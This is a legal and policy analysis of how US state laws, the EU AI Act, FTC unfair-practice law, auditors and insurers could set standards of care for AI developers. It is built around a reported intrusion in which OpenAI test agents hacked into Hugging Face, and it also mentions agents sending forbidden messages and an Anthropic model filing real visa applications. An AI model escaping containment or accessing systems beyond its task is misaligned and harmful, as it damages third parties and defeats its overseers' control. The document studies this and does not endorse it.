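The RAISE Act wasn't in force in July. If the same thing happened in New York in 2027, the same doubts about deception would arise, because the Act copies SB 53's four categories. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) repeats the wording on deceptive models, including the exception for evaluations. But a developer would have only 72 hours to report, starting when it knew enough to reasonably believe there had been an incident, which could be before it had concluded that there was one. New York's new office can also write rules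 and consider further reporting requirements, which might let it ask about near misses. California's agency has no comparable general power under SB 53.

European law leaves the most doubt, including whether it covers the models at all. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". OpenAI didn't plan to release the research model, so it looks exempt, even though it caused most of the damage. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use can bring a model under the Act when the internal process is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A hacking test doesn't clearly meet either condition. However, Article 55 requires providers to address risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, which would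 mean little if the Act did not apply before release.

If the Act applies, OpenAI can point out that Article 55 requires adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and that ExploitGym tested for dangerous abilities. The Commission could reply that running such a test with poor containment violates the duty to mitigate risks, and both arguments could be right.

The intrusion may still not be a reportable "serious incident". The Act's definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission would have to argue that copying code seriously harmed Hugging Face's property, or that exposing data breached somebody's rights. The definition also refers to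 AI "systems", while Article 55 regulates models. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't resolve this, because it excludes general-purpose models with systemic risk.

### Enforcement so far

No court has yet ruled on what SB 53 requires. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied it, saying the wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The dispute was about what OpenAI had promised, so a vaguer framework would have given the group less basis for its accusation.

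California's November suit over the Hugging Face intrusion relies on older law. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, the penalty under its Unfair Competition Law. That law can treat a breach of another statute as unlawful business conduct, so SB 53 may still matter in the case. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, so victims can't collect them, and the RAISE Act expressly creates no private right to sue.

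In Europe, the timing favours OpenAI. The duties already applied in July 2026, but the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August, about three weeks after the break-in. OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't fine it for what happened earlier. That argument would be weaker if the same failures continued into August. Before imposing any fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, so a quick decision was always unlikely. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

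### Federal attempts to displace state law

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI but has not passed a comparable law of its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order. According to IAPP, it is meant to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. The order also requires officials to propose a federal law overriding state laws that conflict with national policy.

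To defeat a state statute in court, the Justice Department must show that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. It might argue that California burdens interstate commerce by regulating companies in other states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that SB 53, unlike the RAISE Act, doesn't expressly limit its geographical reach. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law that barred the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, nearly all of which were raised in other states. A developer might do better with a free-speech argument, because SB 53 forces companies to publish statements about their own risks.

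Congress could displace these laws much more easily. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes Newsom defending state action "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. California and New York also let their agencies accept a federal reporting system in place of their own if it is at least roughly as strict, even if it is only a nonbinding guidance document. A developer that chose to comply through such guidance and then ignored it would violate state law, so either state could turn voluntary federal advice into an enforceable duty.

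The wording of a federal law would matter more than whether it replaced SB 53. If it displaced only state rules on frameworks and incident reports, a company like Hugging Face could still sue for negligence, and complying with SB 53 doesn't relieve a developer of duties under other laws. If it displaced every state law on AI development, including the general law of negligence, developers could be left with no duty of reasonable care unless a new federal standard imposed one.

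## Can a government punish conduct under a standard it never wrote down?

SB 53 barely specifies how carefully a developer must run its tests, so officials who wanted to act over the intrusions of 2026 have mostly turned to older laws, such as those against unfair business practices and public nuisances. These laws don't mention AI, so a developer accused under them can object that it had no fair notice of what they required. Fair notice is the principle that people must be able to know what the law forbids before the state punishes them.

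### Laws that are too vague

American courts read the Constitution's guarantee of due process as requiring fair notice, so they can strike down a law for being too vague. In 1926 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma statute that punished public contractors for paying less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Men in the same trade earned different amounts, and a locality could be a town or a county, so a contractor couldn't work out what he owed.

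Vagueness also gives officials too much choice about whom to punish. Jacksonville, Florida, had a vagrancy ordinance that covered "habitual loafers" and people who wandered about without a lawful purpose. Police used it to arrest two white women and two black men who were driving to a nightclub together. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1972.

But a legal system can't do without words like "reasonable". In 1913 the US Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to criminal antitrust law, and Justice Holmes wrote that often "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree. In 1921, in the case of a St Louis grocer who had sold sugar, the court struck down a law against charging "unjust or unreasonable" prices for necessities as too vague. The two decisions are hard to reconcile. One difference is that jurors in the sugar case had no agreed starting point for judging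 a fair price. Most jurors do have one for careful driving, because they know roughly what it looks like. Judging whether an AI system was tested carefully is probably more like judging the price of sugar.

Courts tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation than in criminal laws. In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois village's rule that shops needed a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. A record shop that also sold pipes had complained that it couldn't tell which items the rule covered. The court reasoned that a business can be expected to read the rules for its trade and can often ask the regulator what they mean. It also reasoned that a civil penalty does less damage than a conviction.

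A required mental state can make a vague law fairer, as a 1952 case shows. Federal rules told drivers carrying dangerous liquids to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". A company sent a lorry of carbon disulphide through the Holland Tunnel between New Jersey and Manhattan, and the load exploded, injuring about sixty people. "Practicable" is vague, but the statute punished only those who *knowingly* broke the rule. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that the company knew of a safer route it could practicably have used, or had deliberately avoided finding out. The court let the prosecution go ahead, since anyone who knows that much has had fair notice.

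A law could treat hacking tests the same way. If Congress made it a crime to knowingly run one without practicable containment, a prosecutor would have to show that the developer knew of better containment it could have used. Recklessness, which requires awareness of the risk, gives a defendant similar protection. The Hawley–Murphy bill gives less, because a developer could be guilty if it merely had "reason to know" what its agent could do and its safeguards weren't reasonable. A company with no safeguards would still probably lose a vagueness challenge, though one with mediocre safeguards would have a better chance, because courts usually look at the defendant's own conduct before considering harder cases.

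English courts have accepted a criminal standard that is at least as open. In a trial for gross negligence manslaughter, jurors must decide whether the defendant's carelessness was bad enough to be criminal. Two junior doctors, convicted of the offence after a patient died of an infection they had failed to treat, argued that this test made it too uncertain, but the Court of Appeal rejected their argument in 2004.

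### Hotel passwords and a cancer laboratory

Data security is the closest precedent for AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has sued many companies for protecting customers' data badly, though it had no general rule on data security. It relied on a statute that prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. By early 2014 it had settled 50 such cases.

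Congress has limited what "unfair" can mean. Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), the FTC can declare a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions:

- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers
- consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves
- benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury

Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's network three times in 2008 and 2009. They took the payment details of more than 619,000 customers and ran up at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, and that one hotel's system used "micros" as both user name and password. Wyndham replied that the FTC had never said what security it expected.

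In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeal court rejected that defence. It held that Wyndham wasn't entitled to know exactly which precautions the FTC wanted. It was enough that the company could have foreseen that a court might find its conduct unfair under the statute, which requires a comparison of costs and benefits. The judges pointed to the FTC's 2007 guide to data security and its complaints against other companies. They also thought Wyndham should have seen the danger after the second break-in at the latest. The case then settled without a fine.

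The court would have required clearer notice if the FTC had asked it to defer to the agency's interpretation of the statute. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies in that way. Many businesses had wanted that change, but it may have weakened their fair-notice defence, because they can now argue less often that they were entitled to the clearer notice.

LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory in Georgia. Its billing manager installed a file-sharing program to get music, which exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such data. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeal court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's conduct had been unfair, but struck down the order as unenforceable because it only required the company to be reasonable.

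The decisions are compatible because *Wyndham* was about whether the government could sue over past conduct, while *LabMD* was about what it could order a company to do next. Suppose a judge orders a developer to "maintain a reasonably safe testing programme", and a month later an agent escapes at night. The FTC says that a reasonable programme would have had an engineer on duty, and the developer's expert says that automated monitoring was enough. The judge can punish the developer only for disobeying a clear command, and there was nothing about night staff in the order. If she adds that requirement now, she is writing the rule after the escape. She will have to do the same in the next dispute, and will soon be managing the laboratory.

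A judge could enforce an order that forbade hacking tests unless an engineer was watching and able to stop them. But a developer might obey that order and still lose control of its agents, which is a weakness of any precise rule. The judge could also order the developer to keep its agents out of other people's computers, by whatever means it chose. That order is clear, but it comes close to strict liability, because even a careful developer might fail to obey it. After *LabMD*, the FTC began to write more detailed orders, with named safeguards and regular checks by an outside assessor, and an order on AI testing would probably include both.

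The wording of an order matters especially to the FTC because it usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice. Instead, it gets an order against the company and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. So the FTC can sue under a standard it never wrote down, but it generally has to write the standard into an order before it can punish anyone.

### The FTC's investigation

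On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed an investigation, opened in the summer, into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, the latest step it has confirmed, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and the agency also plans to question senior executives under oath.

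FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when their instructions to agents in a security test result in a hack. Some lawyers and officials Johnson interviewed thought the FTC could treat such hacks as an unfair practice.

The Hugging Face intrusion would be an awkward test case for that theory. Hugging Face could not reasonably have avoided the injury, since it didn't know the test existed. But the statute protects "consumers", and Hugging Face is a company that OpenAI wasn't selling anything to. The agents also copied little customer data, so the FTC would have to rely on injury that was likely but didn't happen. OpenAI would cite the benefit of finding out what its models can do. The FTC could answer that better monitoring would have preserved nearly all of that benefit.

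OpenAI would have a weaker fair-notice defense than it might expect. The FTC has published no guide to containing AI agents and can't cite a series of earlier cases, as it could against Wyndham. But OpenAI had three warnings before it restarted its tests on 7 July, and repeated warnings counted heavily against Wyndham.

A charge of deception would be simpler. If a company told customers that it monitored its agents around the clock, the FTC could check whether it did, without deciding how much monitoring is reasonable. The agency's demand for marketing materials suggests that it is considering such a charge. As with SB 53, a company that has promised little is harder to hold liable.

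### California and Florida

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models don't carry out or enable cyberattacks. Ensuring this is a stricter duty than taking reasonable care, and the announcement names no statute that imposes it. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The inquiry led to a lawsuit on 16 November, in which the state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance.

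Neither of those terms is precise. In 1999 California's supreme court called the usual definitions of an "unfair" practice "too amorphous" and wrote a narrower one, but only for disputes between competitors. Lower courts still disagree about which test applies in consumer cases, and some have adopted the FTC's three conditions. Unlike the FTC, California can ask for penalties immediately, so fair notice matters more there.

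For the nuisance claim, the state can cite a case about lead paint. Ten Californian cities and counties sued companies that had promoted the paint for use inside homes decades earlier. In 2017 an appeal court held three of them responsible for cleaning up many of the houses, although no rule had banned the paint or its promotion at the time. But the court required proof that the companies had actually known of the hazard when they promoted the paint. California accuses OpenAI of acting "knowingly", and if it can prove that, it will also have largely answered any complaint that OpenAI lacked notice.

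Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court on 28 September to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing any new model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. He had sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* (The Free Press Journal) lists the claims as deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance. A federal judge had sent the case back to state court earlier in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). No ruling had been reported by late October, when *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* (Hindustan Times) described the request.

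Part of this request would pass the test in *LabMD*, which Florida's state judges don't have to follow but may find persuasive. If OpenAI trained a new model without asking for anyone's approval, a judge could see that it had disobeyed. But the request doesn't say who counts as independent, whether an update to an old model makes a new one, or what the outsider should look for, so the outsider would have to supply the missing standard.

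WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) describes other demands in the motion. One would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, which is fairly clear. Another would stop ChatGPT from seeking engagement "through conversation prolongation". This is less clear, because it could cover a chatbot that ends an answer about fractions by offering another exercise, as a good teacher would.

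Uthmeier also argues that OpenAI has publicly endorsed such an order, because Altman has called for a slower pace. In his brief, quoted by Engadget, he writes, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." The argument is clever but weak, because Altman was talking about the whole industry, and supporting a limit on every company doesn't mean agreeing to be the only one that follows it. OpenAI answered that it would work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". It had also paused training of its most capable models three days before the motion, which makes the emergency harder to show while the pause lasts.

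### Is old law good enough?

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, says there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books" and that officials can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous products. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's first AI adviser, also favours holding developers liable. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that he and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. They use existing law mainly to argue against regulation, whereas Khan wants officials to start enforcing it.

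They share a good argument, which is that old laws still apply and their broad wording covers accidents that no legislator foresaw. Congress never said how a hotel should store card numbers, but companies learned a good deal from the FTC's settlements about what the agency expected. Law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2014 that these settlements had come to work much like a body of decided cases. In a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, Hartzog now says that AI companies could, in the worst case, face "massive liability", both civil and criminal.

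The first objection is that many old laws require intent and foresight. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, points out in the same article that negligence is hard to prove when a model misbehaves in a way nobody has seen before. He fears "victims without perpetrators". This problem is serious for the first accident of each kind, but much smaller by the fourth escape from a test environment, when such behavior is no longer new.

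Delay is a bigger problem. Hackers first broke into Wyndham's network in 2008, and the appeals court ruled in 2015. LabMD's file had leaked by 2008, and its case ended in 2018, after the laboratory had closed. AI developers replace their models within months. A ruling in 2033 on how OpenAI should have run ExploitGym would have little practical use, although other developers could still learn something from a quick settlement.

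Case-by-case enforcement also lets officials choose whom to pursue first, which was one of the court's two concerns about Jacksonville's vagrancy law. OpenAI has complained of being singled out. That rarely works as a legal defence, since a driver can't escape a speeding ticket by showing that others were speeding too, but the complaint is fairer when no one has written down the standard.

### The Super Intelligence Force

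The White House has tried to use existing law without fully explaining how. On 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Ferguson as one of its vice chairs. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) The task force has 120 days to make recommendations to the president, and part of its job is to consider whether existing liability laws can be used against AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

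The Force's first public warning came after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). On 9 October the Force announced that companies "must immediately disclose" incidents and repair any harm. It called this an obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

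A task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one. Within about a week, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training. These may still matter in court, because the guide that counted against Wyndham wasn't binding either. A developer that ignores the new practices will find it harder to claim later that it had no notice. The practices came too late to count against OpenAI for its conduct in July.

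Clayton said of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Scott Kupor, another vice chair, says the Force will work with the Justice Department and other agencies to make the rules "abundantly clear" to the industry. The News International's *how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI safety* reports that the Force is focusing on standards for developers drawn from existing criminal and civil law. Those standards would help with notice, but existing law mostly requires developers to be reasonable, so the Force would have to add the details itself. Careless developers fall outside the targets of the Justice Department's own task force, created on 5 November, which is looking for foreign agents, criminal gangs and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just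 launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

By 12 November the Force had softened its tone. It urged regulators not to punish companies whose defences had been overwhelmed by AI attacks, because organisations "that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place" now faced a different risk (Geller, *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*). Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg, says that the relief would last 12 months and was meant to encourage AI companies to report incidents (*توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*). CNA instead describes the relief as an incentive for critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and power companies (*Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*), which fits Geller's account better.

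Either way, the government conceded that the meaning of "reasonable" had changed within months, without anyone rewriting a law. A hacked power company can use that concession to defend itself, but it may hurt a developer, because a test environment that was good enough for last year's models may not be for this year's.

In early December the Force met the companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have an independent oversight committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The accord isn't binding, but the FTC can sue a company for deception if it falsely advertises that independent auditors have checked its models.

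## Who could supply the missing standard?

Courts and agencies can work out what careful AI development means, but they do it one case at a time, and each case often takes years. Standards bodies, outside auditors, insurers or governments acting together might set a standard sooner. To be useful, they would have to understand frontier models, revise their rules about as fast as the models change, and stay independent of the companies they judge. A court or regulator would also have to give their rules some legal effect.

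| Candidate | Expertise | Speed of revision | Independence from developers | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European standards bodies | Good, though many of the experts work for companies | Years | Partial | Strong: regulators presume that a company following the standard complies |
| EU Code of Practice | Good | Months | Partial: independent authors, but each company sets its own limits | Moderate: helps a company show that it complies |
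| Outside auditors | Scarce | Yearly | Partial: the company pays them | Weak: evidence in a lawsuit |
| Insurers | Good on losses, thin on AI | Yearly, when policies renew | Good: they lose money if they are wrong | None outside the insurance contract |
| Agreements between governments | Varies | Usually years | Good, but governments want their own companies to win | Usually none for companies until national law adopts them |

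No candidate does well on every count. Auditors are probably the best hope for the next few years, because they will look inside the companies regularly, but legislators or courts would have to give their findings legal force.

### A law that came before its standards

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". It leaves engineers to specify, in technical standards, how to measure accuracy and how much is appropriate.

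Article 40 gives those standards their legal effect through a "presumption of conformity". Suppose a company's software misjudges 8 per cent of applicants. Without a standard, the company and the regulator have to argue about whether that is acceptable. If a standard allows up to 10 per cent, the regulator must presume that the company complies with the accuracy requirement unless the regulator can show otherwise. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, and it applies only to "harmonised" standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request and the Commission then lists in the EU's Official Journal.

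In 2023 the Commission asked for the AI standards by April 2025. The committee responsible, JTC 21, missed that deadline. The main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying them so that "standards, specifications and guidelines" would be ready first, as its vice-president Henna Virkkunen put it in TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

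The law granting the delay took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, education and policing. For AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a toy, they start on 2 August 2028.

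Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU has only gained time, because the duties were excessive and have hardly changed. In Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a member of JTC 21 calls the delay a gift to companies that keep preparing, and points out that harmonised standards are only one way to show compliance, so a company could have met the original deadline without them.

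The delay also gave companies an incentive to slow down future standards. Many of the experts who draft European standards work for companies that will have to follow them, and the late standard has given those companies at least an extra year to comply. Nobody has shown that anyone stalled on purpose, but outsiders can't easily check. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the drafting organisations more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The new dates are fixed, however, so another late standard would not automatically postpone the duties again.

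The bigger weakness is slowness. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that a European standard takes six years on average and that in October the Commission proposed cutting this to four. If a committee had started work when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its standard would have been due in November 2026 under the proposed target and in 2028 at the six-year average. When a standard is late, the Commission can also write "common specifications" itself, and these carry the same presumption of conformity.

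JTC 21's standards would not have helped with the Hugging Face intrusion even if they had been finished on time, because they are for hiring software and medical devices, not for containing hacking tests. Article 40 could give the same presumption to developers of general-purpose models, but only if someone first writes a standard for them.

### The Code of Practice

The EU uses a Code of Practice as a stopgap for general-purpose models. Independent experts started drafting it in autumn 2024, consulted about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners, and finished in July 2025. The AI Act lets a company rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, although following it doesn't trigger the presumption of conformity in Article 40. The Commission has said it will mainly check whether signatories keep to the Code.

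The Code's safety chapter covers only the most powerful models. A company that signs it must identify the serious risks of its model, always including four: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. For each risk, the company defines measurable levels of danger, usually in terms of what the model can do. It decides in advance which level it would accept, leaving a margin for errors in its tests. It tests the model and continues developing or releasing it only if the result meets those criteria.

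The company therefore chooses its own limit. Suppose one developer will accept a model that breaks into a well-defended test network in up to 1 attempt in 50, while another will accept at most 1 in 500. Both have models that succeed once in 100 attempts. The first developer can continue, but the second has to stop or add safeguards, although the models are equally dangerous.

California's SB 53 has the same weakness, since it also holds developers to promises they write themselves. Signatories to the Code, however, must show the Commission their unredacted frameworks, and the AI Act requires them to mitigate serious risks whatever they have promised. The Commission could tell the first developer that 1 in 50 is too lenient, but it would then have to say what limit would be strict enough, and the Code contains no figure it could use.

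The Code is more specific about reporting. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention such breaches. OpenAI has signed the Code, so the five-day rule may have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, if EU law covers an unreleased research model.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

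Signatories also have to let independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a company searches and can't find anyone qualified. The drafters evidently doubted that there were enough qualified evaluators for all the signatories.

### Three state laws on auditors

Three US state laws from 2026 could help create an auditing profession for AI. Only Illinois's requires frontier developers to hire an auditor.

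Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to pay for an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10 of the Act, which copies much of SB 53. The central duty in that section is to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so the auditor mostly checks whether the company has followed rules it wrote for itself.

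The auditor can see unredacted documents and must explain any important departure from the framework. The report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The developer has 30 days to publish it, with redactions for trade secrets and security. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Section 10 gives the developer no protection from lawsuits in return for the audit.

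Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers, show what such an audit could achieve. Both resumed hacking tests the morning after an escape, though Alder had promised to wait a week and Birch had promised only a review. Alder's auditor has to report a broken promise, while Birch's may find full compliance. But the auditor must also examine internal controls, so Birch's report could reveal that nobody on the safety team had the power to stop a test, a fact that would not have emerged under SB 53.

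California's SB 813, signed on 9 September, creates approved auditors called independent verification organisations, which developers are not required to hire. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approval. Applicants must show that they are competent and independent, and they propose their own tests and methods. The agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Antitrust law limits what those competitors may agree on.

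A developer that is audited under a standard identified through the new process gains a little in court. If someone sues over harm from its AI, "the fact that an audit has been performed" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts already treat compliance with private standards in much the same way. Because the clause refers to having had an audit rather than passing one, a developer with a terrible audit could still tell the jury that it had been audited, but the plaintiff's lawyer would presumably present the findings.

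An early draft of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered much more. Courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved private body had certified its model by the time of the injury, though the victim could have tried to prove otherwise. This would have been close to a safe harbour and would have let private certifiers decide what reasonable care meant. Developers would also have chosen which certifier to pay, so strict certifiers might have lost customers to lenient ones.

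Legislators dropped both the presumption and a later proposal, recorded in a California Assembly analysis, to let auditors assess models against an "advanced safety standard" that could have been stricter than state law. The audits covered by the final version check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 mostly requires a frontier developer to follow its own framework.

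The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone selling such audits in California must register, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not check their own work, or assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area within the past 12 months. They must keep their evidence for ten years and disclose what they were unable to examine. An earlier draft also barred them from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit. The final version only bars them until the audit ends, so they may be lenient with a company they hope will hire them.

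### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

Developers have also promised outside checks that no law requires. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a one-page document and notes that Trump called the approach "self-policing".

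Each company that signed the White House AI accord agreed to four layers of oversight: controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because each company decides what its controls are meant to do, a developer that planned to leave its agents unmonitored at night could pass the audit. The signatories chose no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, but agreed to meet regularly to establish standards.

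One stricter promise in the Accord is that the controls should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Although no court can enforce this promise, it describes a result, so an auditor could report a failure whenever an agent escaped, without first deciding how much care would have been enough.

The Accord may still have an indirect legal effect. If all six companies do hire outside auditors, a jury could treat that as evidence of what careful developers do, and a competitor without an outside auditor would have to explain why.

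Two of the signatories had already gone further. In his September essay on slowing AI development, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the lab. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

Embedded evaluators could learn much more than visiting ones. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion arrived only after it was over. An evaluator already working at OpenAI could have seen the agents' forbidden messages in May, when OpenAI's staff noticed them, and asked why the tests were continuing after the alarm on 27 June.

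It would also be easier to prove that a company was reckless if it had ignored an evaluator's written warning. That makes the arrangement riskier for the developer and more useful to everyone else. However, evaluators know that a company that invited them in voluntarily can usually ask them to leave.

### Can anyone audit without a standard?

Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that an early version of AB 1405 was "premature" because AI auditing has no objective standards. She argued that registering auditors without clear standards would lead to audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust". Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who testified for the bill, said that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements" and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI, according to Citizen Portal.

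Bennett has a point, which the enacted law partly reflects. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". If none are, an auditor can still check whether a company did what it promised, such as keeping an engineer on duty at three in the morning, but can't certify that one engineer was enough.

Ellerveld's comparison with accounting is better than it may look, because financial auditors also started work before they had settled standards. In 1938, about $19 million of the assets of McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, turned out not to exist. Its auditors had approved the accounts without visiting the warehouses to count the stock, and at the time most auditors would have done the same. Within a year, the profession responded to the failure by making it normal practice to observe the counting of stock and to confirm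 debts with the customers who supposedly owed them.

AI audits could develop in the same way if people can compare them. Suppose five auditors examine five developers, and four report that an engineer can stop any hacking test within ten minutes. The fifth developer needs three hours. Its lawyers will now advise it to meet a ten-minute standard, even though nobody planned one.

This would require published reports, and only Illinois requires companies to publish them. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives the report to the company. Under SB 813, approved auditors send the state yearly summaries of their methods, but not their findings about particular companies. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so even in Illinois the public will get only a few reports a year, with parts blacked out.

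Financial auditing also shows how payment can compromise independence. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved misleading accounts. AB 1405 forbids auditors to check systems they helped to build, but it generally lets them sell other services to a company they audit unless those services would be expected to impair their independence.

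Repeated audits can establish which precautions a careful developer takes, but they are less likely to establish how much risk it may accept. A hundred good audits could confirm that a model breaks into 1 network in 50 without settling whether that rate is tolerable. People outside the company bear most of the risk, so a legislature has a better claim than an auditor to decide how much is acceptable.

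### Insurers

An insurer can charge careless customers more without defining reasonable care, because it only needs to estimate the chance of a loss. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $500 million of damage. The expected loss is $5 million a year, and an insurer might charge $7 million to cover its costs and make a profit. If keeping an engineer on duty halves the risk, the premium could fall to $3.5 million. A developer that can do this for $1 million then has a good reason to, even if the law doesn't require it.

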